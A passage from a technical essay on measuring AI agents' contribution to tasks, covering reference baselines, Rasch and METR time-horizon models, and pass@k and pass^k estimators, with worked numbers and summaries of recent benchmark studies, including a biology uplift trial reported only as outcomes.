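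If all n attempts fail, the upper bound on p0 is roughly 3/n, so the difficulty is at least log₂(n/3) bits. Doubling the number of attempts raises this minimum by one bit. Showing by experiment that random typing hits the eight-digit code no more than once in 100 million tries would take about 300 million attempts, all of them failures.

When there are no successes, some analysts add half a success and half a failure to the counts so that they can still calculate a difficulty. With 200 failures, this gives a p0 of 0.5/201 and a difficulty of 8.7 bits. With 2,000 failures, the difficulty would be 12.0 bits. The result therefore mostly reflects how many attempts the testers made.

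The 200 attempts are only useful if something varies between them, such as the state of a website. If the environment is always the same and the agent does nothing, one attempt is as informative as 200. In that case p0 is exactly zero, and testers should report that instead of a bound.

For four successes in 200 attempts, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range for p0 of about 0.8% to 5.0%, or a difficulty between 4.3 and 7.0 bits. The more cautious exact method extends the range down to 0.5%, which corresponds to 7.5 bits.

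The tested agent clearly does better than the older one, but the size of its contribution is uncertain. The estimated ratio of 10 between the two agents has an approximate 95% interval of 3.6 to 27, so the contribution lies between about 1.9 and 4.8 bits. More than nine tenths of the variance behind this interval comes from the reference's four successes.

Zero counts are common in real tests. In an experiment from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation kit for small coding agents, the unmodified agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and never solved 83 of them. Two modified versions solved seven of those 83 tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper doesn't count these seven tasks as gains, because the unmodified agent would occasionally solve such tasks too.

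With no successes in eight runs, the upper bound on p0 is 31%, so the difficulty could be as low as 1.7 bits. If the unmodified agent solves a task 5% of the time, it will fail all eight runs about two times in three. A group of 83 "never solved" tasks may therefore include some that this agent can solve occasionally.

### The same agent against three references

The invented task has two references so far, and adding a third shows how much the answers can vary. Suppose 40 programmers each try the task once with their ordinary tools, and 30 succeed. The table uses exactly 20% for the tested agent's p1.

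| Reference (invented data) | Successes | p0, with 95% limits | Difficulty in bits | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 0 of 200 | at most 1.5% | at least 6.1 | at least 3.7 |
| Older agent | 4 of 200 | 2% (0.8% to 5.0%) | 5.6 (4.3 to 7.0) | 3.3 (2.0 to 4.7) |
| Programmer with ordinary tools | 30 of 40 | 75% (60% to 86%) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7) | −1.9 (−2.1 to −1.6) |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The agent makes the repair far more likely than leaving the program alone would, and more likely than the older agent does. A company that used the agent in place of a programmer would get fewer repairs per attempt. The counts are too small to show that the older agent does better than leaving the program alone. If those two options were equally good and produced four successes between them, all four would come from the same option about 12%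 of the time.

On a single pass/fail task, the choice of reference can't change which of two agents ranks higher. If one agent succeeds 20% of the time and another 10%, the first contributes one bit more under any reference, because both success rates are divided by the same p0. With more than two grades of outcome, the ranking can depend on the reference.

In such cases, a reference agent can supply the default distribution for scoring each state's optimization power in bits. Testers run the agent many times from the same mix of starting states and record how often each state occurs at a chosen time. This allows comparisons that an ordering of the states doesn't. Suppose there are four possible final states. Agent A reaches the best or the third best with equal probability, while Agent B reaches the second best 99% of the time and otherwise the worst. The ordering alone can't determine which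 agent is better, since that depends on how much better each state is than the next.

If the reference reaches each of the four states equally often, the states score 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits, from best to worst. Agent A then averages 1.21 bits and agent B 0.99. If the reference instead reaches them with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the states score 3, 2, 0.42 and 0 bits, and A averages 1.71 and B 1.98. Changing the reference reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed. Testers who grade outcomes on a scale with several levels should therefore choose the reference before they see how the agents compare.

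### A reference measured in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and other websites. One group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while filters blocked AI tools for the other 76.

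The trial kept other conditions as similar as possible across groups. Before being assigned to a group, everyone received four hours of training in using language models, including those who would not get to use them. The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols and with as many tries as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The reference probability is therefore the chance that a novice completes all three within eight weeks, over any number of attempts.

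Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed the three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In bits, the interval for the models' contribution is −2.1 to +1.4. The result is compatible with a large reduction in the success rate, no effect, or more than a doubling.

So few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the observed reference rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

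Other outcomes were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a post-hoc analysis that combined all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, or 0.5 bits, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

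The post-hoc estimate is probably the better guess at the size of the effect, because it uses much more of the data than just nine successes. But it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, and the researchers chose the analysis after the low completion rates were known. It is reasonable to expect a modest benefit from these models, but the trial didn't demonstrate one.

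The trial's result applies only to the reference it used. It had no group without internet access, so it doesn't show how much a novice with language models gains over one with neither models nor internet access. It also doesn't cover later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Whether a reference is a fact or a belief

Other commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* answered the complaint that a default exists only in someone's mind by arguing that every measure needs one. In their view, people who claim to measure optimization objectively have also chosen a default, even if they don't state it.

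One attempt to avoid defaults uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about either. A process might then count as optimization if it makes the world simpler to describe. This doesn't fit most agent tasks. For example, a user may ask for a check for empty passwords to be added to a login program, and the corrected program may need a longer description than the flawed one.

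A controlled experiment, like the one with the room-tidying robot, is more practical. The biology trial shows how much measuring the reference can matter. Its organisers planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) predicted 12.0%. The measured rate was 6.6%. These rates correspond to difficulties of 2.4, 3.1 and 3.9 bits.

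Suppose the researchers had saved money by testing only the group with language models and taking p0 from the survey. The 5.2% success rate would then have given a contribution of −1.2 bits, as if the models had more than halved the novices' chances. Using the planners' figure instead would have given −1.9 bits. The comparison with the internet group gives −0.3 bits, well within what chance could produce. For cell culture, by contrast, far more of the internet group succeeded than the researchers had anticipated.

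A measured reference is still somewhat uncertain. With five successes among 76 people, the 95% interval for p0 runs from about 2.8% to 14.5%. That range excludes the planners' 18.8% but includes the survey's 12.0%, so the survey may have been close to the true rate and the internet group may have scored below it by chance.

An experiment also can't settle which reference to use. Testers could have measured novices without internet access just as objectively, and would have obtained a different p0. Once they specify who acts, with which tools, for how long and from what starting point, the value of p0 is a matter of fact, but the choice of specification depends on what decision the result is for.

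Some goals come up only once, such as negotiating the sale of a particular company. Testers cannot repeat the talks without the agent to measure p0, so they have to forecast it, perhaps from similar sales. A contribution calculated from that forecast is still usable, but testers should label it as a forecast and show how it changes across the range of p0 that informed people consider plausible.

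## Estimating difficulty from many agents' results

Testers can measure p0 directly only if they have one reference that they can run many times on every task. Benchmark developers more often have results from dozens of agents that each tried a task once or a few times. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses such results to estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, so the whole group of agents replaces the single reference.

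### The Rasch model

The data form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. A cell contains 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and stays empty if the agent never tried the task. The simplest model of such a table is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It has one number for each agent, the ability θ, and one for each task, the difficulty β. The probability of success is the logistic function of the difference:

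p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An agent with ability 1 solves a task of difficulty 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. An agent with ability 2 would solve it half the time, and one with ability 3 would solve it 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty, θ − β, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, on every task.

On the invented task, the tested agent's odds are 12.25 times the reference's, which corresponds to an ability gap of ln 12.25 = 2.51. If the Rasch model held, the odds ratio would be 12.25 on all other tasks too. Even with this constant ability gap, the contribution in bits would be smaller on tasks where the reference is already likely to succeed.

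A computer fits the model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. The fitted difficulties of two tasks can differ even when their failure rates are the same, as another invented example shows. A weak group of agents solves task A 27% of the time, and a strong group solves task B 27% of the time, so A and B have the same failure rate. Both groups also try task C, which the weak group solves 27% of the time and the strong group 73%. The log odds on C are −1 and +1, so the strong group's ability is 2 units higher. Task B must then be 2 units more difficult than task A. Without a shared task or agent, the results would give no basis for comparing A with B.

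### What fitted difficulty is relative to

An agent with ability 101 also solves a task of difficulty 102 with probability 27%. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the data can't determine where zero lies and analysts have to choose a zero point. They often set the average ability to zero. If someone then adds strong agents to the table and the average rises by one unit, every task's difficulty falls by one unit, although no task has changed.

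Fitted difficulty is therefore not the unlikelihood of the goal without a system. Getting from one to the other requires a particular reference agent, with ability θ0:

difficulty in bits = log₂(1 + e^(β − θ0)).

On the invented task, β exceeds the reference's ability by 3.89, which gives log₂(50) = 5.64 bits, as before. A stronger reference would give fewer bits for the same β.

It may be tempting to represent "no agent" by a very low ability, but this doesn't work. In the Rasch model, the success probability approaches zero as ability falls, whereas the do-nothing agent on τ-bench passes some of the impossible requests every time. Guessing on multiple-choice questions causes a similar problem. When METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a logistic model to such questions, it added a parameter for chance accuracy. The usual form is

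p = c + (1 − c) × (logistic function),

where c is 0.25 for a question with four options. For an agent task, someone has to run a trivial agent to find out what c is.

If no agent solved a task, no finite difficulty fits the results best, because a higher value always fits the failures slightly better. Analysts either leave the task out or assume in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, in which case the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

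### A table of 497 agents

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fits the Rasch model to results from 17 agent benchmarks, which cover programming, web navigation, mathematics, cybersecurity and other work. The collection has 415,470 outcomes. The main analysis uses 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. That makes about 2.6 million possible agent-task pairs, at least five sixths of which have no recorded outcome.

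Krsteski and Meyer checked the fit with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value of θ − β than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the fitted values gave 0.937. But much of this improvement comes from knowing which agents are strong. The AUC was still 0.715 when they assigned the same difficulty to every task, and 0.806 when they gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark.

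The 0.937 also comes from the observed pairs used to fit the model. It shows that one number per agent and one per task summarise the table well, but they may predict new attempts less well. Predicting difficulty before any agent runs, which is the question in the title, was harder. Predictions from task descriptions and similar features had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the fitted difficulties when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 when the whole benchmark was new.

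Krsteski and Meyer warn that β is only the apparent difficulty. It can also reflect strict grading, infeasible tasks, the agents' familiarity with a task, and noise. Suppose a grader rejects half of all correct solutions. An agent that solves the task half the time then passes only 25% of the time, and its log odds fall from 0 to −1.1. From the table alone, the task appears to require 1.1 more units of ability. Similarly, θ can reflect the quality of the scaffold and its tools, though *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fits separate abilities for the model and the scaffold.

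### Human time as the difficulty scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes its difficulty scale from people instead of from other agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take for tasks that an agent completes with 50% probability. METR hires professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

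p = logistic function of s × (ln h − ln t).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and the slope s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h serves as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty.

Suppose an invented agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A 12-minute task is a tenth of its horizon, so its odds of success are 10^0.6, or about 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. On a 20-hour task its odds are about 1 to 4, or 20%. If the invented task from earlier takes a person 20 hours, this agent's success rate matches the tested agent's. With the same slope, the reference's 2% on that task corresponds to a horizon of under two minutes. The odds differ 12-fold and the horizons 65-fold, whereas with a slope of 1 the horizons would also differ 12-fold. A large ratio between two horizons can therefore correspond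 to a more modest difference in success on any one task.

METR measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so it can fit each agent separately, and adding a new agent doesn't change any task's difficulty. The scale's zero point isn't arbitrary, because the scale is in units of time. But the scale depends on the people METR hired. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and little context for the task, so someone who already knows the project would be faster.

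The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than a person. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. An agent with the OpenAI model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that this agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time thus leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for this agent.

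### How firm the horizons are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and reports that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for some agents, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The newest update is from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work related to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a time horizon of about a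 working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand from The Information, a news outlet, so some caution is warranted.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. They were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't infer much about performance on this kind of work from a horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers.

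The horizons also have wide error margins and vary by type of task. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. One attempt to correct for this suggested reducing those horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

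Because each agent's curve has its own slope, an agent's horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the agent's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those few failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also tried a common slope for all agents. To test it, METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. The common slope predicted best among the alternatives METR compared. It also makes the method a Rasch model whose difficulties come from human times. I would therefore trust the common slope more for comparing agents, although it doesn't correct problems with the human times or the choice of tasks.

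In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mainly criticises that choice. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents complete much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. In OpenAI's data, the horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, because a benchmark that needs automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Both sets of results can be correct for the tasks they cover, so a horizon should always be reported with a description of the tasks used to measure it.

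### How closely fitted difficulty follows human time

If human time and fitted difficulty measured roughly the same thing, testers could estimate one from the other and save the cost of timing people. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. Their model adds a slope a for each task, called its discrimination:

p = logistic function of a × (θ − β).

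A high value of a means that a small advantage in ability greatly raises the chance of success. For METR's tasks, a was 3.92, so an agent half a unit above a task's difficulty would solve it 88% of the time. For GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional tasks, a was 1.10, and the same advantage would give a success rate of only 63%. A language model graded GDPval's results, and noise in the grading could have flattened the curve.

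On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with fitted difficulty. The line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues used this line to estimate human times for tasks from the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time people took to first solve the puzzle, but R² was only 0.45.

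The range of times is one likely reason for the lower figure. METR's tasks take people from seconds to many hours, and over such a wide range even a rough relationship produces a high R². Krsteski and Meyer tried a similar calibration on 1,676 tasks from their collection and found a rank correlation of only 0.42. Fitted difficulty can probably distinguish a one-minute task from a ten-hour one, but not a one-hour task from a two-hour one.

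The Cybench test also excluded every puzzle that no model had solved, because Liu and colleagues considered difficulty estimates for them unreliable. The test therefore can't show how well the method works on the hardest tasks, where timing people costs the most. When they deleted half of the recorded outcomes at random, the difficulty ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97). This suggests that the method tolerates random gaps in the data, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with a different group of agents.

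Using their estimated times, Liu and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models doubled about every six months. They treat this as independent support for METR's results, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human times to convert difficulty to time.

They also reduced repeated attempts to a single result, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of them. Ge and colleagues did the same for one of their benchmarks. On the invented task, the reference's 2% success rate and the tested agent's 20% would both count as failures, and the whole 3.32-bit contribution would disappear. A model fitted to every attempt would keep that difference, although fitted values also depend on how many attempts count as one result.

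### Joining whole benchmarks

Many developers publish only a total score for each benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar logistic curve to 1,324 such scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with one capability per model and one difficulty and slope per benchmark. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks, just as the weak and strong groups could be compared through task C. To ensure enough overlap, they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

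When the model includes slopes, both the zero point and the size of a unit are set by convention. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. One unit corresponds to a roughly 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon, whereas one unit in *BRIDGE* corresponds to a factor of 2.26 in human time. Numbers from separate fits therefore can't be compared without a conversion.

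Capability on this scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). But the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because few models score well on them. When scores are near zero, small changes in them have a large effect on the estimate. With a slope of 1, a score of 2% instead of 1% changes the estimated difficulty by 0.70 units, more than the 0.55 units by which the leading models improved in a year.

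Totals also don't show which tasks a model solved, and the result depends on how developers group tasks into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions roughly twice the weight. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the paper's five authors work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

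### When one ability number fails

Separate scores are useful because agents have different strengths. In the earlier example of ten tasks, which is an extreme case, the reference agent always solves two tasks and the tested agent always solves two others. A Rasch model fitted to these two agents would give them the same ability and predict a 50% chance of success for each agent on each of those four tasks, when the true chance is 100% for one agent and 0% for the other.

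Real differences are milder. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their single capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The single number still predicted most scores well, so it is a reasonable summary for broad comparisons, but it is much less suitable for estimating how much an agent adds on one kind of task.

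Contaminated tasks, whose solutions the agents' language models may have seen in training, cause a different error. If all the agents benefit equally, the task gets a low difficulty estimate and the statistical model still fits well. If only some of them benefit, the statistical model overestimates their abilities and their success on tasks they haven't seen.

Broken tasks look hard because agents often fail them. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such tasks by comparing each task's fitted difficulty with the difficulty predicted from its features. They give two examples from the audit, with difficulties standardised within the benchmark. A task whose description lacked necessary information had a fitted difficulty of 1.46, and one with signs of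 contamination had −0.51. The predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both. As expected, the first task was harder than predicted and the second was easier, but the prediction did not help tell them apart because the fitted difficulties alone would have put them in the same order.

If strong agents pass a task no more often than weak ones, its slope is close to zero, which suggests that success depends on something other than ability. But if every agent fails, the slope can't be estimated, and someone has to solve the task or read its grader to find out whether it is possible.

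Even a few broken tasks can ruin estimates at high reliability. METR points out that if errors in the tasks kept every agent's success rate at or below 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon would be zero for all of them, however capable.

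## What repeated attempts do to the split

The values of p0 and p1 depend on how many attempts count as one result. The tested agent succeeds in 20% of single attempts at the invented task. If the testers let it try ten times and count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, its success rate rises to about 90% with the same model, scaffold and task. Whether the extra attempts make the agent's contribution look larger or smaller depends on how many attempts the reference gets.

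### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took it from earlier work on translating pseudocode into programs and applied it to Codex, an OpenAI programming model. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it with a benchmark for customer service, where an agent that handles a request correctly only occasionally is of little use.

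If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With one attempt, the chance of at least one success and the chance that every attempt succeeds both equal p, the success rate per attempt. With three attempts at p = 75%, the first rises to 98% and the second falls to 42%.

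A high pass@k only helps someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of picking the best of k samples with prior knowledge of the tests. They tested a version of Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5%. They also tried choosing one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems, keeping only about 7 of the 40 percentage points that the extra samples had gained.

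### The same number of attempts for both sides

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ k × p.

Making k attempts multiplies the chance of success by at most k, so it adds at most log₂ k bits. Ten attempts add at most 3.32 bits, and a hundred add at most 6.64. The gain is close to this limit when success is rare, because few groups of attempts then contain more than one success. On the invented task, ten attempts add 3.19 bits for the reference but only 2.16 for the tested agent.

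If only the agent gets ten attempts, its success probability is 89.3% against the reference's 2%, so its contribution appears to be 5.48 bits. The difference between single attempts accounts for 3.32 of those bits, and the extra attempts account for the other 2.16. A reader who doesn't know about the ten attempts would attribute all 5.48 bits to a better agent.

The comparison looks very different when both sides get the same number of attempts.

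| Attempts each (invented task) | Reference | Tested agent | Contribution in bits | Difference | Ratio of −ln(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 3.32 | 18 points | 11.05 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 89.3% | 2.29 | 71 points | 11.05 |
| 100 | 86.7% | nearly 100% | 0.21 | 13 points | 11.05 |

The contribution in bits shrinks because the agent's success rate has less room to rise than the reference's. The difference in percentage points grows until each side has 12 attempts, then shrinks. Only the last column stays the same. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, and its negative logarithm is k times that of a single failure, so k cancels when the agent's logarithm is divided by the reference's. For any k, the agent is as likely to succeed at least once in k attempts as the reference is in about 11k.

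The right row depends on what the comparison is for. A company that will let an agent try ten times should compare it with what the reference achieves in ten tries, and the 2.29 bits measure the agent's value under that policy. The constant ratio is more useful for describing the agent itself, as long as the attempts are independent.

Requiring all k attempts to succeed has a simpler effect on bits. It multiplies the contribution by k, because the ratio of p1^k to p0^k is the single-attempt ratio raised to the power k, and it multiplies the difficulty and the shortfall by k too. On the earlier task, the reference succeeds 80% of the time and the tested agent 98%, so the agent contributes only 0.29 bits in a single attempt. If a customer needs ten successes in a row, the reference manages this 10.7% of the time and the agent 81.7%, so the agent contributes 2.93 bits.

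### Why retries don't add a fixed amount of ability

The Rasch model expresses ability in log odds, and ten attempts add more to some agents' log odds than to others'. On the invented task, they raise the reference's log odds from −3.89 to −1.50, a gain of 2.40, and the agent's from −1.39 to 2.12, a gain of 3.50. The gap between them grows from 2.51 to 3.61, although neither the agent nor the reference has changed.

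The odds ratio grows with the number of attempts, from 12.25 for one to 37 for ten and about 750 million for a hundred. The gain from repeated attempts also depends on the task. On a task that an agent solves half the time, ten attempts raise its log-odds of success by 6.9. If the Rasch model fits single attempts well, it will therefore fit best-of-ten results badly, and analysts who mix the two in one table will get distorted ability estimates.

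There is a scale on which the gain is constant. Since −ln(1 − p) is multiplied by k, its logarithm grows by ln k:

ln(−ln(1 − pass@k)) = ln(−ln(1 − p)) + ln k.

On this scale, ten attempts move both the reference and the agent by ln 10, or 2.30, and the gap stays at 2.40. A statistical model that replaces the logistic function with

p = 1 − exp(−e^(θ − β))

can therefore treat k attempts as an addition of ln k to ability θ. But this only guarantees that the model handles retries consistently. Whether it fits single attempts at many tasks as well as the logistic curve does is an empirical matter, and either curve may fit poorly.

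### Estimating both measures from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task. The unbiased estimates, which are right on average over many repetitions of the test, are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. The second gives the share that contain nothing but successes. Both require n to be at least k; Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

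For the tested agent, with 40 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 89.9%. Putting the observed 20% into the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives nearly the same result, 89.3%, but the choice of formula matters a lot when there are few attempts. If the true p is 20% and the testers make only ten attempts, the simple formula gives 76% on average, compared with the true 89.3%. The average is too low because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The curve p^k bends upwards, so the simple formula for pass^k is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

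Being unbiased doesn't make an estimate precise. With exactly ten attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 100% if any attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of these estimates. For pass^k it is

Σ w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r = 1 to k,

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k recorded attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Two such groups contain 2k − r different attempts, which all succeed with probability p^(2k − r). Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. On the invented task, the standard error of pass@10 is about four percentage points for the agent and eight for the reference.

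If no attempt succeeds, both the estimate and its calculated standard error are zero, so testers should report an upper bound instead, as they would for p0.

These formulas also give meaningless results if n isn't the number of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that set n to the number of unit tests run on one submission and c to the number it passes. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although both programs are wrong. In a simulated benchmark with eight runs per task, this error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for three agents whose correct scores were between 0 and 0.12. The data are mostly synthetic, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

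### Uneven tasks

A benchmark average of 20% doesn't determine the average pass@k. If every task has a 20% success probability per attempt, the agent solves 89.3% of them on average within ten attempts. If the agent always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, it solves 20% no matter how many attempts it gets.

Most benchmarks lie between these extremes. In a third invented benchmark, the share of tasks with a success probability below x is x^0.25. The average success probability is again 20%, but it is below 1% for nearly a third of the tasks and below 0.01% for a tenth of them.

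| Invented benchmark | 1 attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks alike | 20% | 89.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Widely spread tasks | 20% | 49.8% | 71.4% | 2.4% |
| A fifth always solved, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When success rates vary more between tasks while their average stays the same, pass@k falls and pass^k rises. Testers should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average them, because applying the formulas to the average success rate assumes that every task has the same success rate.

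On real benchmarks, the chance of success clearly varies from problem to problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample. If every problem had the same chance of success, ten samples would have solved 97% of them, but 100 samples solved only 70.2%. Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which one sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred samples almost guarantee a success on the first two and give a 39% chance on the third. They also found that the best temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, rises with the number of samples, k. For one smaller model it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. Published results for small and large k may therefore come from different temperatures, and so from different values of p, the chance that one sample succeeds.

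In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran language models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% all 20 times. If the tasks had all been equally difficult, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and about two in a million all 20 times.

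Claude Opus 5 had a higher average, 66.50%, and solved 47.53% of the tasks on every one of 20 attempts. Anthropic writes that by k = 10, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) approaches 100%, while pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) falls to 0%. This is true of a single task with a moderate success rate, but averages over tasks with very different success rates can stay far from both limits.

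Unevenness can even reverse a comparison. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated colleague. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 42.5% of its attempts and Grok 4.7 completed 36.5%. But Sol failed all eight attempts at 11 tasks, while Grok did so at only three, so pass@8 is 56% for Sol and 88% for Grok. Sol's contribution relative to Grok, calculated from these averages, is +0.22 bits for one attempt and −0.65 bits for eight.

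Two agents' ranking can't reverse on a single task with independent attempts, because the agent with the higher p also has the higher pass@k for every k. A reversal in the averages therefore means each agent is better on some tasks. Rupawalla considers the differences in average success on these tasks inconclusive, and 25 tasks are too few to rank the agents firmly.

### Why averages can follow a power law

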